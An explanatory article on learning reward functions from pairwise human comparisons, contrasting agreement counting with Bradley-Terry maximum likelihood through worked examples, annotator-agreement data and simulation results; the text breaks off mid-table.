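# Fitting Rewards to Human Comparisons by Counting Agreements or by Modeling Noise

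## Comparisons, rewards and the two criteria

Reward learning from comparisons is a family of statistical methods that turn human judgments of the form "this one is better than that one" into a number for each item, called its reward. The rule that assigns these numbers is a reward function. The items can be tennis players or paintings, but in AI they are usually answers from a language model, and the learned reward is then used to train the model. Ernst Zermelo introduced the best-known statistical model for such data in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

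People contradict one another and themselves, so in most real datasets no reward function agrees with every judgment. Whoever fits one has to decide what counts as a good fit. One option is to pick the reward that agrees with the most judgments. The other is to assume a probabilistic model of how people choose and pick the reward under which the recorded choices were most likely. The two criteria often produce the same ranking, but they can produce different ones even on a dataset of thirty judgments about three answers.

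### What people record, and why they compare

A comparison is one recorded judgment that one item is better than another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical large collection from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Each of its 40,476 samples contains a conversation and two replies from different language models. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no option for a tie, though annotators could declare both replies invalid. The team kept the three judgments closest together and rounded their average to a whole number, but discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Pairs whose rounded average was zero stayed in the published data, but the team did not train on them.

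Most developers discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this the most common practice. The winner is only the better of the two answers, and both may be wrong.

The first problem with asking people for scores is that they use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 is another's 4. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aesthetic dimensions and also compare the paintings in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into one ranking for each task and computed Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among rankings that runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as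 many comparisons as ratings, which could by itself have made the comparison rankings more consistent, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

The same person can also score the same answer differently at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched an existing dataset for exchanges that the same annotator had scored more than once. One annotator had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Scores can also be too coarse to capture a preference. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA collection, annotators both rated answers on a five-point scale and compared them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred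 one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The case for comparisons has weaknesses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent study by Dsouza and Kovatchev that found ratings and preferences about equally reliable. Comparisons also have no absolute scale. Someone who prefers one painting to another has not told us whether either is good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings whose ratings agreed closely to anchor their rankings to the 1–5 scale.

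### What the reward is for

Comparisons cover only the answers that people saw. A reward function fitted to those comparisons can also score answers that nobody has judged. In current practice, the reward function is a language model with one extra layer that converts the model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number.

Lambert describes two main uses of a reward function. The simpler use is to rank candidates. The system generates several answers to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the best, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. The other use is to train a policy, the model that writes the answers. The policy produces an answer, the reward function scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

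Picking the best of several answers requires only their order, so any two reward functions that rank the answers the same way will pick the same one. Training a policy also depends on the sizes of the rewards, because the algorithm weighs a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. A criterion that gets the order right but leaves the differences between rewards arbitrary may therefore be enough for picking an answer but not for training a policy.

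### The two criteria in formulas

Both criteria start from the same quantity. For each comparison, take the reward of the preferred item and subtract the reward of the other. This is the reward gap, written d:

d = r(preferred) − r(other)

The gap is positive when the reward agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the gaps unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of a reward. When every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, they also cannot determine how an answer to one prompt should score against an answer to another.

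**Counting.** The agreement count is the number of comparisons with a positive gap. Its complement is the 0-1 ranking loss, the share of comparisons that the reward orders wrongly. For n comparisons:

0-1 ranking loss = (number of comparisons with d ≤ 0) / n

Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the agreement count. A gap of zero counts as a miss; otherwise a reward function that gave every item the same number would get a perfect score. The loss depends only on the sign of each gap, so rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for three items have the same loss as rewards of 300, 2 and 1.

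**Modeling the choice.** The Bradley-Terry model gives each comparison a probability. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one item is the logistic function of the reward gap:

P(preferred beats other) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap in reward is zero. Statisticians call a curve used this way a link function because it links the gap to a probability of choice. A gap of 1.1 corresponds to odds of about three to one, and a gap of 2.2 to odds of about nine to one.

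If the judgments are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its comparisons. Maximum likelihood picks the rewards that make this product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign and dividing by n gives the log loss:

log loss = average of ln(1 + e^(−d)) over all comparisons

Minimizing the log loss therefore maximizes the likelihood. The log loss depends on the distances between rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the agreement count, but it turns a prediction of 60% into one of about 98%, which changes the log loss.

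A single comparison shows how differently the two losses behave:

| Reward gap | 0-1 ranking loss | Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.7% | 5.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.693 |
| +5 | 0 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The graph of the 0-1 loss is a step, flat at 1 up to a gap of zero and flat at 0 after it. The log loss is a smooth curve that falls almost in a straight line on the left and levels out toward zero on the right. Moving the gap from −5 to −10 raises the log loss from about 5.0 to 10.0, while the 0-1 loss stays at 1. A single comparison with a gap of −5 adds as much log loss as about seven ties, or about 750 comparisons with a gap of 5. An optimizer can follow the slope of the log loss, but the flat parts of the 0-1 loss give it no direction to move in, which is one reason the best count is hard to compute.

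### How often annotators agree

How much the choice of criterion matters depends on how noisy the labels are, and preference labels are very noisy. de Langis and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, and had three new people judge which answer in each pair was more helpful. The new judgments matched the original labels 59% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Anthropic's researchers had reported 63% agreement with their annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 among the new annotators. If people choose each of the two options about equally often, that corresponds to two annotators agreeing on roughly 62% of pairs.

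Expertise and effort increase agreement between annotators, but only up to a point. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real work tasks, specialists compared finished work from their own occupations. They spent over an hour on an average comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time. Agreement among the human annotators in *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data with language models, was close to 80%, near the top of what recent work reports.

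Some published figures are far higher, usually because the data was filtered. Dataset builders often report a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which again puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, and which penalizes large disagreements, such as "much better" against "much worse", more heavily than small ones. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3, after removing outlying judgments and the pairs on which people disagreed most. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.489 in the raw judgments. Keeping the three closest judgments per pair and dropping the widely split pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping the pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a figure for HelpSteer2 below even the raw one, at 0.389, and reports 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four judgments each.

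People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons between answers to their own ChatGPT queries after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" preferences and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. The sample is small, and some participants may have switched to "about the same", which was also an option, rather than to the other answer. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unstable to use, so they built and tested their reward model with only the strong ones.

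A larger study in a different domain had similar results. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the pairs twice in every session, and 404 participants completed at least three sessions. On average, participants gave a different answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and they were least consistent on the pairs with the most trade-offs between the patients.

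A rough conversion turns agreement into an error rate. Suppose that every pair has one correct label, and that each annotator independently reverses it with the same probability f, the flip rate. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − f)² + f²

Agreement of 63% then implies a flip rate of about 25%, agreement of 71% about 18%, and agreement of 80% about 11%. Between one label in nine and one in four would therefore be wrong, which is a lot of error for any fitting method to handle. This assumes that each comparison has one correct label, which is doubtful because two people may want different things from an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that some labels express no preference at all, because annotators must answer even when they have no view. They accept that judgments probably reflect something stable when one answer is clearly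 better.

### Three answers, thirty comparisons

A small example with noisy labels illustrates the two criteria. A group of annotators compares three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C, with ten comparisons per pair. A beats both B and C by 6 to 4, and B beats C by 10 to 0.

Counting comes first. Three answers can stand in six orders, and the agreement count of each follows directly from the results:

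| Order, best first | A against B | A against C | B against C | Agreement count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The order A, B, C agrees with the most comparisons, 22 of 30, which gives a 0-1 ranking loss of about 27%. No reward function can do better, because it can agree with at most the majority side of each pair, and 6 + 6 + 10 = 22. Any rewards that put the answers in this order are therefore an exact fit, meaning that their agreement count is proven to be the highest possible.

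The Bradley-Terry fit depends only on the gaps between rewards, so we can set the reward of C to 0 and solve for the other two. Setting the derivative of the log loss to zero shows that each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. A won 12 comparisons, B won 14 and C won 4. The rewards that meet the condition are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B.

The gap between B and A is 0.305, which gives B a 57.6% chance of beating A and A a 42.4% chance of beating B. A beats C with probability 77.6%, and B beats C with probability 82.4%. Over ten comparisons per pair, the expected number of wins is 4.24 + 7.76 = 12 for A and 5.76 + 8.24 = 14 for B, which matches the actual counts.

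So the Bradley-Terry model puts B first. It predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, although B won only 40% of their comparisons, and its order satisfies 20 comparisons, while the best possible order satisfies 22. But it fits better by its own measure, log loss, which is 0.560. If A's reward must be at least as high as B's, the lowest possible log loss is 0.565, when both rewards are 1.39.

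The two orders are close on both criteria, separated by two comparisons out of thirty on one and by 0.005 points on the other. If people chose between A and B by coin flip, A would still win six or more of ten comparisons 38% of the time, so the data hardly settle which answer people prefer. But a system that has to show a user one answer would show A under the first criterion and B under the second. The results differ because the criteria rest on different assumptions about noise, which affect how they treat C's ten straight losses to B.

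## What each criterion assumes about noise

Counting agreements implicitly assumes something about how people make mistakes, even though it involves no probabilities. The reward with the best count is also a maximum-likelihood estimate under a noise model in which every label is equally likely to be wrong. In the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, errors become rarer as the reward gap grows.

### Counting as maximum likelihood

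Suppose that the items have a correct order and that errors are independent, with a constant flip rate f below one half. If an order agrees with s of the n comparisons, then s labels must be correct and n − s must be flipped, and the probability of the data is

(1 − f)^s × f^(n − s)

Taking logarithms gives

log-likelihood = n ln f + s ln((1 − f)/f)

The first term is the same for every order. The second rises with the agreement count s, because (1 − f)/f is greater than 1 when the flip rate f is below one half. The order with the highest agreement count is therefore the most likely, and finding it doesn't require knowing f. At a flip rate of 25%, each additional agreement makes the data three times as probable.

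The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made this argument about voting in 1785. Young's *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994) illustrates it with 100 people who choose between two options and are each right 60% of the time. A vote of 55 to 45 is about 58 times as probable if the majority is right as if the minority is right.

With three options, majorities can form a cycle, so that no order agrees with all of them. In one of Condorcet's examples, sixty voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. The order b, c, a agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise votes, more than any other, so it is the most likely to be correct. It overrides only the narrowest majority, a over b. Condorcet did not get the right answer for more than three options, but Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits him with a statistically correct rule for finding the most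 likely ranking. The general version of that rule is to choose the order that agrees with the most pairwise votes.

A constant flip rate is a strong assumption because it means that people prefer the worse of two answers as often when one is excellent and the other useless as when the two are nearly equal in quality. In the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants were more consistent in their strong preferences than in their slight ones, which suggests that the flip rate is not constant.

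Counting agreements also assumes that all annotators are equally reliable, since it gives every judgment the same weight. If their flip rates differ and are known, the likelihood weights each judgment by ln((1 − f)/f), where f is the annotator's flip rate. By Young's calculation, someone who is right 90% of the time should get about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time.

### Flips that become rarer with distance

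The Bradley-Terry model has a flip rate too, but it depends on the pair. The chance that a label contradicts the rewards is 1/(1 + e^|d|), where |d| is the size of the reward gap. This chance falls from 50% at a gap of zero toward 0% as the gap grows. Labels that mostly favor one item in a pair are therefore evidence of a large gap, and a single label that contradicts a large gap lowers the likelihood sharply.

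Both likelihoods can be applied to the thirty comparisons from the previous section, in which A beat B and C by 6 to 4 each and B beat C by 10 to 0. The order A, B, C disagrees with 8 of the 30, so its best-fitting flip rate is 8/30, or about 27%.

| Pair | Log-likelihood with constant flips, A first | Log-likelihood with Bradley-Terry, B first |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, 6–4 | −7.15 | −7.35 |
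| A against C, 6–4 | −7.15 | −7.50 |
| B against C, 10–0 | −3.10 | −1.93 |
| All thirty | −17.40 | −16.79 |

The Bradley-Terry model fits better overall, entirely because of B's ten straight wins over C. It gives each of those wins a probability of 82%, while the constant-flip model gives each 73%. The constant-flip model fits the two closer pairs slightly better.

The difference of 0.61 means that the data are about 1.8 times as probable under the fitted Bradley-Terry model. This is weak evidence for that model, especially because it has two reward gaps to adjust, while the other model has one flip rate and a choice of six orders. The two criteria disagree about A and B because they treat C's ten losses to B differently. With a constant flip rate, those losses show only that B is better than C. In the Bradley-Terry model, they also raise B's reward by enough to outweigh its narrow loss to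 A.

### Total wins against pairwise majorities

When annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the items by their total number of wins, because the fitted rewards must make each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. An item with a higher reward than another has a better chance against each of the remaining items, and a better than even chance when the two meet, so its expected total is higher and its actual total is too. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes this as a familiar result.

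If comparisons are independent and the win totals contain all the information about the items' strengths, the model must be Bradley-Terry. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reviews this result, which is from Bühlmann and Huber (1963).

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each item has one win. Reversing all three results leaves those totals unchanged, so if only totals matter, the cycle and its reverse must be equally probable. This is true exactly when the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, which is the property that defines the Bradley-Terry model.

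The same reversal works on the thirty comparisons. The second row below reverses one such cycle, and the third reverses another:

| A against B | A against C | B against C | Total wins of A, B, C | Best order by count | Order by Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 6–4 | 10–0 | 12, 14, 4 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| 5–5 | 7–3 | 9–1 | 12, 14, 4 | A and B tie for first | B, A, C |
| 4–6 | 8–2 | 8–2 | 12, 14, 4 | B, A, C | B, A, C |

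Bradley-Terry produces the same rewards and likelihood for all three datasets. The last dataset is close to what the fitted model predicts. In the original data, A's majority over B departs from the model, and the fit treats this departure as chance.

Condorcet and his rival Jean-Charles de Borda argued over the same issue in the eighteenth century. Borda's rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate lower, so a candidate's score is their total number of pairwise wins across voters. Condorcet objected with an example of 81 voters, in which Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Paul gets 109 points and Peter 101, so Borda's rule puts Paul first even though Peter beats both of the others. Condorcet complained, as Young quotes him, that the rule used votes about Jack to decide between Peter and Paul.

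Whether votes about Jack are relevant to ranking Peter and Paul depends on how people choose. If every vote reflects a single scale of quality plus noise, Paul's better result against Jack is good evidence that he ranks higher on that scale, and Peter's one-vote lead over Paul among 81 voters is very little evidence against it. If voters use different grounds to compare Peter with Paul than to compare either with Jack, Condorcet is right that the votes about Jack are irrelevant.

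Condorcet's own noise model does not always favor the majority winner either. Young points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option, which can differ from the top of the most likely order. For the three answers, the two orders with A first have agreement counts of 22 and 12, and the two with B first have 20 and 18. If all six orders are equally likely beforehand, each answer's chance of being best is proportional to the sum of the likelihoods of the two orders that put it first. At a flip rate of 27%, A is almost seven times as likely as B to be best. At flip rates above about 45%, B is more likely to be best, although A, B, C is still the most likely order. The agreement figures in the previous section imply flip rates well below that, so this difference matters little for typical data.

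### What counting needs

If the flip rate is constant, the order that agrees with the most comparisons is also the most likely one. But counting can find the correct order under a much weaker assumption, which the economist Charles Manski introduced. His *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (1975) gave counting its standard name in econometrics, the maximum score estimator. The estimator picks the parameters that correctly predict the most choices.

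Suppose a person prefers the first of two items when its reward minus the second's, plus a random error, is positive. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Manski's condition only requires the error to have a median of zero for every pair, so it is equally likely to favor either item. The better item then wins more than half the time. As *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) explains, the distribution of the error can otherwise depend on the items in an unknown and very general way. For example, annotators could be right 95% of the time about short answers and 51% of the time about long technical ones, even when the reward gaps are the same.

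Counting works under this condition because it works for each pair separately. If the better item wins with probability p, an order that puts it first gains p agreements per comparison on average, and one that puts it second gains 1 − p. Since p is above one half, the correct order has the higher expected count on every pair. With enough data, the actual counts come close to the expected ones.

Counting requires a weaker assumption about noise but gives less information. According to *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013), the estimator recovers parameters only up to scale and shows only whether a choice probability is above or below one half. It also converges more slowly than standard estimators.

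The threshold of one half is an assumption. *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice* (Komarova, 2026) examines what kinds of behavior produce it. Under some regularity conditions, it holds when people choose the option they value more and the random parts of the two values are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Limited attention can move the threshold. Suppose that one annotator in five reads only the first answer and picks it, while the others compare both fairly. Two equally good answers then split 60–40 in favor of the first, and an answer that wins 55% of the time from first place is the worse of the two. Counting would get this pair wrong, and so would Bradley-Terry, whose curve also passes through one half at a gap of zero. Showing the two answers in random order solves the problem, because each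 then benefits equally from coming first.

### Weak and strong transitivity

A ranking can agree with every pairwise majority only if the majorities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The different assumptions then allow very different results for A against C:

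| Assumption | Chance that A beats C |
|---|---|
| Constant flip rate | Exactly 90% |
| Bradley-Terry | Exactly 98.8% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 90% or more |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | More than 50% |

If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the two odds of 9 to 1 and predicts that A beats C with odds of 81 to 1, or about 98.8% of the time. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, would give 99.5%. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually produce very similar fits. Both satisfy strong transitivity, so neither can represent a case in which A beats C only 60% of the time. Zhang and Chen (2025) use this case in *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* as an example that weak transitivity permits and strong transitivity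 rules out.

The three answers from the previous section show how such a pattern might arise. Suppose B is a copy of C with one mistake corrected, while A has a completely different style. Everyone prefers B to C, but people are divided on A's style, with 60% preferring A to B and 60% preferring A to C. A is the majority winner, yet fewer people prefer A to C than prefer B to C, which strong transitivity forbids.

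Bradley-Terry can still rank items correctly when strong transitivity is violated. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.6. If every pair is compared equally often, A averages 1.5 wins per round, B 1.0 and C 0.5, so ranking by total wins gives the correct order. With three items, B is wrongly ranked above A only if the gap between B's and A's win rates against C is larger than the gap between A's and B's win rates against each other. This happens with the three answers, where the first gap is 40 percentage points and the second is only 20.

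### Ranking hundreds of items by counting

Zhang and Chen studied how well counting works when there are many items, few comparisons per pair and no assumption beyond weak transitivity. For each order, their estimator takes the higher-placed item's wins minus its losses in every pair and adds up the results. The order with the largest sum also has the highest agreement count.

They proved that this order is consistent, meaning that the share of wrongly ordered pairs goes to zero as the number of items, n, grows. The number of comparisons per pair does not have to grow, and most pairs can have none. The theorem requires that every pair has the same chance of being compared, up to a constant factor, and that this chance does not shrink faster than (ln n)/n.

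How quickly the errors disappear depends on how close the contests are. If the better item's winning probability always exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is at most of order (ln n)/(nu), where u is the largest chance that a possible comparison takes place. If the winning probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the bound is the cube root of that quantity, because many pairs are close to coin flips.

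The theorem handles both cases with a distance that gives less weight to close pairs. This distance is the number of wrongly ordered pairs, k, times the square of the average margin among the k closest pairs. A pair's margin is the difference between its two winning probabilities. Zhang and Chen showed that the distance for counting is at most of order (n ln n)/u, and that no method can guarantee an order better than n/u. Counting is therefore within a factor of ln n of the best possible rate under weak transitivity.

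The theorem's guarantee applies to any order whose count is at least as high as that of the true order, even if a higher count is possible. Zhang and Chen used a local search, which cannot prove that it has found an exact fit, but it met this condition in more than 95% of their simulated experiments. No method can consistently estimate the winning probabilities in this setting, because each pair can have its own link function and only a few comparisons to estimate it from.

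The simulations compared counting with a Bradley-Terry fit in three artificial worlds, with an average of two comparisons per pair and 100 datasets for each setting. In the first, the better item's chance of winning was a random number between 50% and 100%, drawn separately for each pair. In the second, the items formed two groups, and the better item won 75–85% of the time within a group but only 65–75% across groups. In the third, the Bradley-Terry model was true. The errors below are average percentages of wrongly ordered pairs:

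| Simulated world | Items | Bradley-Terry | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random probability for each pair | 100 | 6.83 | 2.69 |
| Random probability for each pair | 500 | 3.27 | 0.57 |
| Closer contests across groups | 100 | 8.41 | 1.66 |
| Closer contests across groups | 500 | 5.37 | 0.29 |
| Bradley-Terry true | 100 | 3.16 | 5.45 |
| Bradley-Terry true | 500 | 1.40 | 2.50 |

Counting agreements does much better than modeling noise when only weak transitivity holds. When the Bradley-Terry model is true, counting makes 70–80% more errors, a performance Zhang and Chen call only slightly inferior.

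The first two simulated worlds are designed to be difficult for Bradley-Terry. In the first, the best of 500 items is as likely to have a close contest with the worst item as with the second best. Comparisons of language model answers probably do not follow this pattern, because people agree more when the difference in quality is large. The simulations show that counting can be much better, but they do not measure how far real preference data depart from strong transitivity.

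Zhang and Chen also ranked 875 professional tennis players from men's matches played between 2000 and 2018. Only 7.13% of the pairs had ever met. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, so they ordered roughly a quarter of all pairs differently. Bradley-Terry put Roger Federer above Rafael Nadal, while counting put Nadal above Federer, in line with Nadal's 24 wins in their 40 career matches. Bradley-Terry ranked Andy Roddick fifth and Lleyton Hewitt eleventh, and counting reversed them. Zhang and Chen attribute Roddick's high Bradley-Terry rank to his five wins in nine matches against Novak Djokovic, whom both methods ranked first.

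They consider the ranking from counting more sensible, and support this with head-to-head records. But counting maximizes agreement with those records, so the comparison favors counting from the start. They did not hold back any matches to test which ranking predicted them better, so the tennis data do not show which method is more accurate.

### What Bradley-Terry recovers when it is false

A Bradley-Terry fit still has a definite meaning when the model is wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what that meaning is. For each pair, let p be the true probability that one answer wins, and q the probability according to the fitted model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

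KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence between the true preference probability for a pair and the model's prediction is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the expected log loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With unlimited data, minimizing the log loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest, by this measure, to the true probabilities on the pairs people compared.

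The closest Bradley-Terry fit can still be far from the true probabilities. In the example, people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts 68% for A against B, 68% for B against C and 82% for A against C. The order is right, but every probability is off by more than 20 percentage points. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time instead of 60%.

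Bradley-Terry can even order the responses differently depending on how often people compare each pair. In the example with thirty comparisons, it puts B above A. Suppose the annotators had instead compared A with B a hundred times, with the same 60–40 split, and left the other pairs as they were. A would then have 66 wins, and the fitted model's expected wins for A must equal that number. If A's reward were no higher than B's, its expected wins would be at most 50 against B and 10 against C, so A must now come first, even though the preferences haven't changed. Counting puts A first in both cases. It becomes sensitive to the mix of pairs when no available reward can match every majority, because the majorities it fails to match can then depend on how often each pair was compared.

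Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, but kept the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the rewards learned from both versions were close to the same target. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was true and 6.6 points when it was false. More data reduces sampling error but not the error from using the wrong model.

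The same work gives a condition under which Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Suppose that, for a given prompt, one process generates the winning answers and another independently generates the losing answers. The odds that y beats y′ are then the probability of drawing y as the winner and y′ as the loser, divided by the probability of the reverse. This ratio splits into one factor for each answer, which is the Bradley-Terry form. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser.

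A developer can arrange this independence by using separate generators for good and bad answers. A common alternative is to create the good answer by editing the bad one. This breaks the independence, so the Bradley-Terry model may not fit, although data without this independence can still have Bradley-Terry probabilities.

How much data a fit needs depends on two things besides the complexity of the reward function. One is the margin, the size of the true reward gaps. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons tie together the answers that matter at test time. If each answer has its own separate reward and the answers fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, connectivity is zero and the data cannot determine which group is better. For the case in which Bradley-Terry is true and the reward function can represent the true rewards, Pukdee and colleagues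 proved that with high probability, for any positive number k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs that the learned reward orders correctly. The complexity term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. A large k makes the subtracted term small, but fewer pairs have gaps that large. So the guarantee is strong only if many gaps are large and the comparisons are well connected.

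In simulations with 16 items, widening the smallest gaps without changing the order made learning more accurate, mainly when data were scarce. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

The team then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback pairs, with labels from another reward model:

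| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Connectivity helps explain why SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins. However, HH-RLHF had slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF, even though its margin is larger and its connectivity is higher. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of training and testing on the same kind of data. The results are broadly consistent with the theory, but four datasets are a weak test of it.

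### Learning with an unknown link function

An assumption weaker than Bradley-Terry but stronger than weak transitivity is that a larger reward gap always means a higher chance of winning, though the exact curve is unknown. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) use this assumption to train a policy directly from comparisons, without first fitting a reward function. They assume that one unknown link function applies to every comparison, rises with the gap, equals one half at a gap of zero, and is symmetric about that point. These conditions imply strong transitivity, so the method assumes more than Zhang and Chen's ranking estimator does.

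The algorithm repeats a simple procedure:

1. It adds a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. It runs the old and the changed policy to produce several pairs of trajectory batches, where a trajectory is one complete run of the task.
3. A judge picks the better batch in each pair.
4. The algorithm takes a majority vote. If the changed policy wins, it moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and if the old policy wins, it moves them the opposite way.

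The direction of the step depends only on the sign of the difference between the two policies. Methods that rely on a known link function also use it to convert the share of votes into an estimate of how much better one policy is, and this estimate is wrong if the link function is wrong.

A majority vote can still pick the wrong policy, because a policy that usually does slightly better but occasionally fails badly may win most comparisons despite a lower average return. Larger batches reduce this problem because their averages are closer to each policy's true average. Zhang and Ying proved that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, up to an error that depends on the batch size and the number of votes. At a stationary point, small changes to the policy no longer improve its average return, but the policy is not necessarily the best one.

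They tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with artificial judges whose choices followed either a logistic or a linear curve. The main rival was ZPG, an earlier algorithm of theirs that works in a similar way but assumes a logistic curve:

| Robot | Judge's curve | ZPG return | Sign-SZPO return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| HalfCheetah | Linear | 1,346 | 1,542 |
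| Hopper | Logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper | Linear | 2,831 | 3,006 |

When the judge changed from logistic to linear, ZPG's return fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%. The two methods differed clearly only on HalfCheetah with the linear judge, since their confidence intervals overlap in the other three settings.

Each update in these experiments used a single comparison between two trajectories, rather than the large batches in the theory, so there was no majority to take. Zhang and Ying suggest that one comparison was enough because the simulated robots behave almost deterministically. They also found that ZPG still learned useful behavior with the wrong curve, which they attribute to its estimates having the right sign even when their size was wrong.

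## Computing the fit: exact search, smoothing and convex substitutes

For a linear reward, minimizing the log loss is routine, but maximizing the agreement count can take impractically long. Five comparisons are enough to show the difference.

Suppose a reward depends on two features of an answer, its accuracy and its politeness:

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × politeness

Answer A scores 2 for accuracy and 1 for politeness, B scores 1 and 2, C scores 0 on both, and D scores 1 and 0. In five comparisons, A beat B, B beat C, C beat A, A beat D, and D beat C. The first three form a cycle, so no reward can agree with all five.

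The agreement count does not depend on the scale of the reward, so we can fix w₁ at 1 and vary only the politeness weight, w:

| Comparison | Reward gap | Agrees with the label when |
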